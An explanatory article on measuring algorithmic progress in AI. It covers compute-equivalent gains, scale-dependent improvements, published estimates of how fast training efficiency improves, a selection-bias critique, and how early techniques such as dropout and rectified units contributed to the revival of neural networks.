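# Compute, new ideas and algorithmic progress in AI: gains that grow with scale

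## What an algorithmic gain is and how it is measured in compute

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs fit the examples better. Neural networks were a minority interest in computer science until a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and they now underlie nearly all leading AI systems. Since then, developers have trained them with far more computation, and researchers have found better ways to design and train them.

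People disagree about whether neural networks succeeded because computers got faster or because ideas got better. One view is that ideas advance at their own rate, so each year's algorithms need less computation than last year's, whatever the size of the machines. Another is that the best ideas help mainly at large scale, which itself helps only with the right ideas. A third is that nobody can separate the two contributions, because how much an idea helps depends on how much computation people use with it.

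Comparing these answers requires a common unit for better ideas and bigger computers, and researchers use arithmetic operations.

### Training compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for models that learn from text. Such a model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Hence

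training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A faster chip would change how long that training took and what it cost, and so how many operations a developer could afford next time, but it would not change the FLOP count.

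Loss is the error a model makes in predicting data it has not seen, so lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary Kaplan and colleagues used would have a loss of about 10.8.

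No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she opened the", many words are possible, and no amount of training settles which one the writer chose. The part of the loss that no model can remove is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the total as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow, while E stays put. They put E at 1.69 for their text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used 1.9 for a different collection of web pages, and the earlier estimates they list run from 1.68 to 2.01. The floor depends on the text and not on the model, so two algorithms that learn from the same text share it. Whatever lies above the floor is reducible loss, and that is where algorithms compete.

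### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or amount of data. It is usually a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor, plus the irreducible loss. For compute it reads

L − L_irr = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute, A sets the height of the curve and α is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.79, wherever one starts. Halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute. Plotted with logarithms on both axes, the curve is a straight line, and a larger exponent makes it fall more steeply.

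The line shows the best result at each level of compute, which not every training run achieves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their methods, they took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Without that step, a badly sized model could make an algorithm look worse than it is.

The exponent depends a good deal on whether the fit includes a floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power law without one and got an exponent of 0.050 for compute. In *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Ding, Course and colleagues (2026) showed that leaving out the floor makes the apparent exponent equal to the true one multiplied by (1 − L_irr/L), where L_irr is the floor and L is the total loss. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an exponent of 0.154 to Hoffmann's fit,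 which has a floor of 1.69. At a total loss of 2.5, the formula turns 0.154 into 0.050. The match with Kaplan's figure is partly luck, since Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams used different text and divided their compute differently, but the floor alone can cause a threefold difference in the exponent.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A better algorithm reaches a lower loss, or a higher test score, with the same compute. How much better is it? A drop in loss on one body of text and five extra points on a mathematics test have no common scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to convert both into training compute. They had in mind techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as teaching it to use a calculator, but the recipe suits any change:

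1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance.
2. Do the same by the new method, again with compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the new method improves performance as much as using five times as much training compute would. The older method, used to determine C′, is called the reference algorithm.

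*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of capability. It reports that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. This figure applies only to GPT-2's level of performance, which is now modest, and doesn't show how much compute would be saved on a much larger model.

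Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain, as Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI explained in a February 2026 newsletter. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP on an algorithm with a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the old algorithm would have needed for the same result. Forecasters like this quantity because it combines hardware and ideas in a single number. They usually estimate it by crediting algorithms with any improvement in capability that growth in compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain.

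The measured gain depends on the models used as a reference. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. With Google's PaLM models, the gain was above 9 on many tests. But the largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling up look less useful than it was and inflated the gain from prompting. With another family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, though those tests also involved less mathematics. On the eighth, without the prompting, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. If the old method stops improving with scale, no amount of compute can make it match the new one, and the gain has no finite value.

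### When the gain grows with compute

The recipe gives the gain at one level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one matches its performance with C/f(C). A published gain is one value of f, and it holds at every level of compute only if f is constant.

Two scaling laws are enough to tell whether it is. Suppose the old algorithm has a reducible loss of A₀ × C^(−α₀) and the new one A₁ × C^(−α₁). A developer trains the new algorithm with compute C. The old algorithm reaches the same loss with compute C′, where

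A₀ × C′^(−α₀) = A₁ × C^(−α₁).

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

gain = C′/C = (A₀/A₁)^(1/α₀) × C^(α₁/α₀ − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. On the logarithmic plot, the two lines are parallel, and the horizontal distance between them is the logarithm of the gain. This is a scale-invariant improvement. If the new exponent is larger, the lines spread apart and the gain grows as a power of compute. This is a scale-dependent improvement, a term that covers any change whose gain varies with compute. The gain can also vary because one of the curves is not a straight line, as when developers use a mistaken rule to divide compute between model size and data.

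Ding and colleagues consider the case where A is the same for both algorithms and the new exponent is k times the old one. The old algorithm then needs C^k compute to match what the new one does with C, so doubling the exponent squares the compute required. This holds only if the two lines cross at one unit of compute. Lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, and if they cross at compute C*, the gain is (C/C*)^(k − 1). Below C* the gain is less than one, so the algorithm with the better exponent is the worse choice for anyone with less compute than that.

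Suppose an old algorithm has a reducible loss of 2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and an exponent of 0.10. A "steady" improvement keeps the exponent and cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss tenfold. A "steep" improvement raises the exponent to 0.15 but is no better than the old algorithm at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old | Reducible loss, steady | Reducible loss, steep | Gain, steady | Gain, steep |
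|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 10 | 100 |
| 10²² | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10 | 1,000 |

A laboratory that tested both improvements only at 10¹⁸ FLOP could not tell them apart. At 10²² FLOP, the algorithm with the steep improvement reaches a loss that the old algorithm would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach.

The example also illustrates a warning from Davidson and colleagues that the size of a gain can depend on which algorithm's compute is held fixed. They fix the new algorithm's compute and ask how many times more the old one needs to match it. Gundlach and colleagues fix the old algorithm's compute and ask how many times less the new one needs. The steady improvement gives a gain of 10 either way. The steep improvement gives a gain of 1,000 at 10²² FLOP if the new algorithm uses that compute, but 100 if the old one does, because the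 new algorithm reaches the old one's loss of 0.50 with 10²⁰ FLOP. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one needs to know which algorithm's compute it refers to.

The problem is worse for effective compute, which multiplies gain by compute and so assumes that a gain measured at one scale holds at every scale. Someone who measured the steep improvement at 10¹⁸ FLOP and applied the result at 10²² would understate effective compute a hundredfold. The reverse mistake would lead a small laboratory to expect compute savings it could not get. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme case in which A stands for algorithms, T stands for training compute, and capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up.

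A gain can also rise without anyone inventing anything new. If a developer adopts the steep algorithm once and then raises compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, its gain over the old algorithm rises from 10 to 1,000. Measured against the steady algorithm, the gain rises from 1 to 100. Measured against the steep algorithm itself, it stays at 1, which means no progress.

### Shifts and tilts in the historical record

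Most estimates of algorithmic progress have assumed that it shifts the line without changing its slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one capability score and modelled the score as k × log(compute) + b. An algorithm that raises b adds the same amount to the score at every compute budget, while one that raises k adds more at larger budgets. The paper's main estimate attributes all progress to b, and its data included too few frontier models at widely different scales to check whether k also changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did let the exponents change over time, but the effect was negligible in its data and was left out of the main results.

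That is weaker evidence than it seems, because newer algorithms have mostly arrived together with more compute. One change of slope and many small shifts can therefore look much the same in the historical record. Training the old and new algorithms at several scales can distinguish these two patterns. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort advances this way in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, comparing each with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one. They class an algorithm as compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at the baseline but helps a lot at the higher level. They add that researchers may still discover such an algorithm in small experiments, before anyone knows how useful it is.

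For language, the most important comparison is between recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The leading recurrent design for language modelling before the transformer was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The transformer, introduced by researchers at Google in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it and gives more weight to the relevant ones. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer has the larger exponent, which would make it a steep improvement rather than a steady one.

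## The view that algorithms improve at a rate of their own

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People can use it to plan for better hardware without knowing which inventions will bring it. Some researchers think algorithms follow a similar trend, in which research cuts the compute needed for any given result by a roughly constant factor each year, and the factor is the same for small and huge models. If so, new algorithms shift the scaling law without changing its slope, and a forecaster can project hardware and algorithms separately and multiply the results.

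Older branches of computing offer a precedent. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) charts the speed of commercial software on 1,892 planning problems that Robert Bixby assembled. On fixed hardware, the software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. Bixby ran a company that sold such software, which is a reason for some caution. An experiment described in *Algorithmic progress in language models* separates the effects of hardware and algorithms more cleanly. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. They ran 2019 programs on 1999 hardware, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both pairings solved about the same number of problems, so better algorithms had helped about as much as better hardware over those twenty years.

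### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown, then at the AI company OpenAI, looked for a similar trend in neural networks. Their baseline was AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took public code for later networks, trained each network until it matched that accuracy, and counted the operations used in training.

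GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. ShuffleNet, from 2018, needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. The compute needed fell by half about every 16 months. Chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months. If new algorithms had mostly changed the slope of the scaling law, progress should have been faster on the harder target, so the similar rates for the two targets favour a steady shift. The rate differs between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Hernandez and Brown thought there might be an algorithmic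 counterpart to Moore's law, but left the question open.

If algorithms improve at a rate of their own, a forecaster can multiply their gains by the growth in compute. Hernandez and Brown did this in "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020). The largest training runs of 2018 used about 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. But Hernandez and Brown were applying a gain measured at AlexNet's level of accuracy to much larger training runs. They called this part of the work more speculative, and thought 25 was probably too low because it left out the ideas that had first made new abilities possible.

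Even the 44-fold gain depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for reducing the size of the training steps often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold, without meaningfully affecting their final accuracy.

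### From one target to a fitted trend

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did not retrain old networks. They fitted one equation to the published results of more than a hundred ImageNet models. In this equation, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and the term for effective compute is

constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute).

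Waiting a year therefore helps as much as multiplying compute by 2.8, since it is equivalent to raising the natural logarithm of compute by 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03. Refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data gave an estimate that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

This equation is linear in the year, so the rate of progress is constant by assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this form because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warned readers not to conclude that the pace of innovation had really been constant.

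### A halving every eight months in language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, extends the approach to text. Ho's team collected results for about 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The tests measured loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. For 231 models, the team had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data they needed. They then kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate.

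They started from Hoffmann's equation for the loss and added the calendar year. A model from year Y performs as if it had more parameters, N, and more data, D, than it really has:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)).

Here Y₀ is a starting year, and g and h are yearly growth rates to estimate from the data. Replacing N and D with these effective quantities gives

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β.

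Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

In the main fit, g is about 0.06 and h is about 0.90, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. Resampling the data gave a median of 8.4 months and a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The later conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* kept the estimate of about 8 months but widened the range to a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

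Only the estimate of total progress was fairly stable. The values of g and h imply that almost all the progress came from better use of data, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and Ho later wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain to parameters. Better training text also has the same effect in the equation as a better algorithm, so the "algorithmic" trend includes both.

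The paper's best-known number is an extrapolation that between 2014, the year of the earliest model with known training compute, and 2023, algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Small changes in the halving time greatly change this figure. Halving every 8.4 months for nine years would give about 7,400, while reaching 22,000 takes a halving every 7.5 months. The ends of the original 95% interval for the halving time give about 190 and about 17 million. Ho's team pointed out that they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data. They also attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to the growth of models and datasets, more than they attributed to algorithms.

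In the equation, the gain of an algorithm from year Y over one from year Y₀ is e^((g + h)(Y − Y₀)), which depends on the dates but not on compute. A model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP therefore gets the same gain as one trained with 10²⁴. The team acknowledged that this was doubtful, since recent innovations might do little for small models and older designs can be more efficient at small scale. They did not claim that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

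The team based its finding that the exponents α and β barely changed over time on a comparison of fits. When only the exponents changed, the equation predicted the results of models left out of the fit about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress. When both the exponents and the efficiencies changed, it predicted them as well as the main version did. But about 80% of the models with known compute lay between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and within that range the team had trouble telling Kaplan's scaling law from Hoffmann's, although the two have very different exponents. The data are therefore a weak test of whether algorithms change the exponents.

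The same assumption shapes the paper's estimate for the transformer. The paper adds a term that lets transformers reduce the loss by a fixed proportion, which rules out in advance the possibility that they reduce it by a larger proportion at larger scale. It estimates the proportion at 4.6%, equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, with an interval from 3 to 46, or to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Under this assumption, even the most famous invention of the period looks like a modest part of a steady trend, which is encouraging for anyone who believes in one.

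### Faster and less certain estimates

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure of what a modern model can do. Ho and colleagues therefore used their combined capability score, k × log(compute) + b, which draws on 1,324 test results for 179 models. They estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so their scores should differ only because of scale. On average, k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b, the part of the score not explained by compute, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

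That estimate ranges from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, and much of the range comes from uncertainty about k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. If k is low, compute adds little to capability, so more of the improvement is credited to algorithms. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time, rather than the most capable ones, the estimate rose to 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

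They also tried a method that needs no value of k. They picked a narrow band of capability and measured how quickly the training compute of the models in it fell. It fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year depending on the band, with a median of about 10. The method can give very inaccurate estimates when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

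*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar method. The 60× is a weighted average across levels of capability. The median was 16×, and the overall expectation for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Ho's review of the field for Epoch AI in February 2026 gave a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That guess covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, which the 2024 paper left out.

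| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests combined | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
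| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The central estimates all indicate fast progress, and some are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three halving times for language models between 6 and 8 months. One is from the 2024 paper, another from a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the third from an analysis of the falling prices of open models. Believers in a steady trend can also cite a test for sudden changes of pace, in which Ho's team compared the rate of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. That fits a fairly smooth trend, though the team had too little data to rule out moderate changes.

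### Easy targets and hard targets

If algorithms only shift the scaling law, the measured rate should not depend on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu checked this for image recognition by estimating the halving time at five levels of accuracy, this time counting only a network's single best guess.

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
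| 88% | 0.7 |

For accuracy targets up to 80%, the rate barely changes, which fits the similar rates Hernandez and Brown found for the AlexNet and ResNet-50 targets. At 88%, close to the best that any model had achieved, the compute needed appears to halve every three weeks. Erdil and Besiroglu's explanation is that developers can bring an early network up to an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. For a hard target, an early network might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from algorithms.

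This is a serious problem for the idea of a single rate, because people who forecast AI care mostly about the hardest targets. The pattern is less clear in language. Ho's team tracked the compute needed to match three models and found that it halved every 15 months for Megatron-LM, every 6 for GPT-2 and every 7 for Gopher, which had by far the lowest loss of the three. The rate of progress in language therefore also depends on the target, but it does not simply rise with difficulty.

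Fitting one equation to all the models, as in the 2022 and 2024 papers, avoids having to choose a target. But the equation assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, so the single rate it produces is partly a result of that assumption.

### Laboratories choose their own compute

Another objection applies to almost every estimate that relies on published models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, observed that the 2024 equation treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality, some have better algorithms than others, and laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in small experiments. The amount of compute is therefore not independent of the quality of the algorithm.

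Whitfill simplified the equation to show the effect. With a very large model and no irreducible loss, only the data term remains, and taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The rate of progress is β_year/β. The last term, ε, is the amount by which a laboratory's algorithms are better or worse than the trend for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the 2024 fit leaves it out. Leaving it out does not bias the fit if ε is unrelated to D.

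If instead the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, loss falls as D rises partly because of the better algorithms, but the fit attributes the whole fall to data. The estimate of β is then too large and the estimate of β_year too small, so the fit understates algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with better algorithms use less data, β is too small, β_year is too large, and the fit overstates progress.

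Better algorithms could go with either larger or smaller training runs. A company with strong engineers may have both good algorithms and large datasets. But a company with better algorithms than its rivals can also win with a smaller training run, while the rivals use more compute to keep up. A comment on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post gives two possible examples of rivals doing this, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and attributes MIRI's high estimate mainly to them. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match them with much less compute, which looks like very rapid algorithmic progress.

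Whitfill estimated how large the bias might be by comparing values of the exponent β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and about 0.04 in the 2024 paper. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. The compute needed for a given loss would then halve roughly every six years, not every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

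Whitfill called this a first pass, and it is probably too pessimistic, because selection is not the only possible reason for the low exponent. Ho's team attributed it to the narrow range of compute in their data. Their main fit also leaves out the irreducible loss, which makes exponents look smaller than they are. But the omission shrinks β_year in about the same proportion as β, so the ratio between them hardly changes. To the extent that this omission explains the low exponent, the rate of progress needs no correction.

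The distortion was milder in a simulation. Whitfill kept the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper and generated artificial losses, setting data efficiency to improve by 45% a year. When the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, the fit gave an improvement of 16.5% a year. When the correlation was −0.5, it gave 93%, close to the figure of about 90% implied by the 2024 paper's own coefficients. A moderate tendency for laboratories with worse algorithms to use more data could therefore double the apparent rate. These results depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

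In the Epoch AI review, Ho accepted the criticism, describing the assumption that all laboratories are equally good as clearly false and Whitfill's argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, because different methods lead to that conclusion and it matches what AI companies report. Ho also compares two OpenAI models that used about the same training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from this Ho estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

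The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all of them use published models, and selection in which models get published could bias the results in the same direction. The comparison with GPT-3 is stronger evidence. The two models used equal compute but had very different scores, which is good evidence that something other than compute improved a great deal, though Ho suspects that much of the improvement came from better training data. But a comparison at one level of compute can't show whether the gain would be the same at another.

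To fix this, Whitfill proposes experiments in which researchers set how much compute each algorithm gets, so that it doesn't depend on the fortunes of competing companies. Gundlach and colleagues have run small experiments of this kind, and their results suggest that most of the measured gain comes from a few changes that save more compute at larger scales.

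## The revival of neural networks explained by compute and by ideas

AlexNet, the starting point for Hernandez and Brown's trend, won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012. Entrants had five guesses at the label of each photograph. AlexNet's five guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years neural networks dominated research on images and speech.

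AlexNet had about 60 million parameters. Its developers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, trained it for five or six days on two video-game graphics cards. They also used several training techniques that were new or little known. People who credit compute for the revival stress the graphics cards, while those who credit ideas stress the techniques. Data was a third factor, since the competition supplied about a million labelled photographs, while earlier collections mostly held tens of thousands.

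### Old algorithms on faster chips

Much of AlexNet's design was old by 2012. Its developers trained it by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how each parameter should change. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. AlexNet was also a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. That design goes back to 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues combined it with backpropagation in 1989. This combination was therefore at least 23 years old when AlexNet won, and computers had become far faster since then.

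Two years before AlexNet, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested the power of old methods in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used the plainest kind of neural network, in which every unit is connected to all the units in the next layer, and trained it by ordinary backpropagation. Few people had tried large versions because deep networks seemed to work no better than shallow ones, and training them would have taken weeks or months. A graphics card made training about 40 times faster.

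The test was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Cireşan and colleagues trained five networks:

| Hidden layers | Parameters (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best earlier method, which was more complicated, had an error rate of 0.39%, or 39 wrong digits. The network with 12 million parameters got 35 wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But a plain network had at least matched the specialists' designs. Its training took five days and would have taken about half a year on an ordinary processor. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, then lowered the error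 to 0.31% by combining several such networks.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded in 2010 that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected methods that combined the two to prevail. Their own method already did so to some extent. Before each pass through the training images, they slightly rotated, stretched and warped them, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. They credited these new examples with keeping such large networks from memorising the digits. The warping technique dated from 2003, when a convolutional network trained with it had reached an error rate of 0.40%. Cireşan and colleagues did not report how their largest network would have performed without warping, so their result is evidence for old algorithms combined with much more compute and artificially enlarged data, not for compute alone.

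In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) made a much more general case for compute. He argued that researchers usually work as if the compute available to them were fixed, which leaves them little choice but to build their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This approach helps at first, but its gains level off, and a more general method that can use more compute overtakes it. Sutton gives examples from four fields. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and in Go, search and learning won twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand. Sutton sees the exponential fall in the price of computation as the underlying cause.

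In terms of scaling laws, Sutton's claim is that built-in knowledge gives a lower error at today's level of compute, but the general method's error falls faster as compute grows and eventually becomes lower. Ideas still matter in this argument, because search and learning are themselves ideas. Sutton also acknowledges that, once the compute was there, "a means was found to put it to good use". But the essay contains no measurements, and Sutton picked the examples with hindsight. A fair test would also have to count general methods that received plenty of compute and still failed.

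Forecasters who reasoned from hardware trends, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had expected machines to acquire human abilities once computers became powerful enough. Their view gained some support when decades-old algorithms began to work on faster chips. But they could not have predicted from the trend in the price of computing that convolutional networks would be the algorithm to benefit, or that training them well would take new techniques.

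### What the new techniques added

The case for ideas rests largely on ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to see how much it contributed. Before 2006, researchers had mostly failed to train networks with many layers. They then found that it helped to pre-train the layers one at a time on unlabelled data before training the whole network on its real task. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) investigated why ordinary training worked so badly without this step.

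Part of the trouble lay in the random values that researchers gave the weights, the parameters on the connections between units, before training. For a layer with n inputs, they commonly drew each weight evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n. Such weights have a variance of 1/(3n). Each unit adds up n inputs, so passing a signal through one layer multiplies its variance by n × 1/(3n), or one third. With five layers of equal width, the variance of the signal that tells the weights how to change shrinks about 3⁵ = 243-fold. Glorot and Bengio proposed drawing the weights with

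variance = 2/(inputs + outputs),

where the two numbers are the widths of the layers on either side. If the widths are equal, the factor per layer becomes n × 1/n = 1, and the signal neither fades nor grows. The calculation treats the units as linear and holds only at the start of training. Glorot and Bengio admitted that they could not explain much of what happened later.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, changed the function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. This function was usually an S-shaped curve, which flattens out when the sum is large and then lets almost no learning signal through. A rectified unit instead outputs max(0, x), where x is the sum, so it passes on any positive sum unchanged. It also takes less computation.

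A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to address this problem. Dropout switches off a random half of the units each time the network processes a training example, so no unit can depend on particular others being there. At test time all the units are on, with their outgoing weights halved. The result resembles an average over a huge number of different networks, without the need to train each one separately.

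| Change | Task | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better starting weights | Artificial images of shapes | 27.15% | 15.60% |
| Better starting weights | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 55.9% | 52.92% |
| Better starting weights | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.76% | 1.64% |
| Rectified units | Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 19.29% | 16.40% |
| Rectified units | Distorted handwritten characters | 36.46% | 32.64% |
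| Rectified units | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.62% | 50.86% |
| Dropout | ImageNet photographs, 2010 competition | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | Speech (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Dropout | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |

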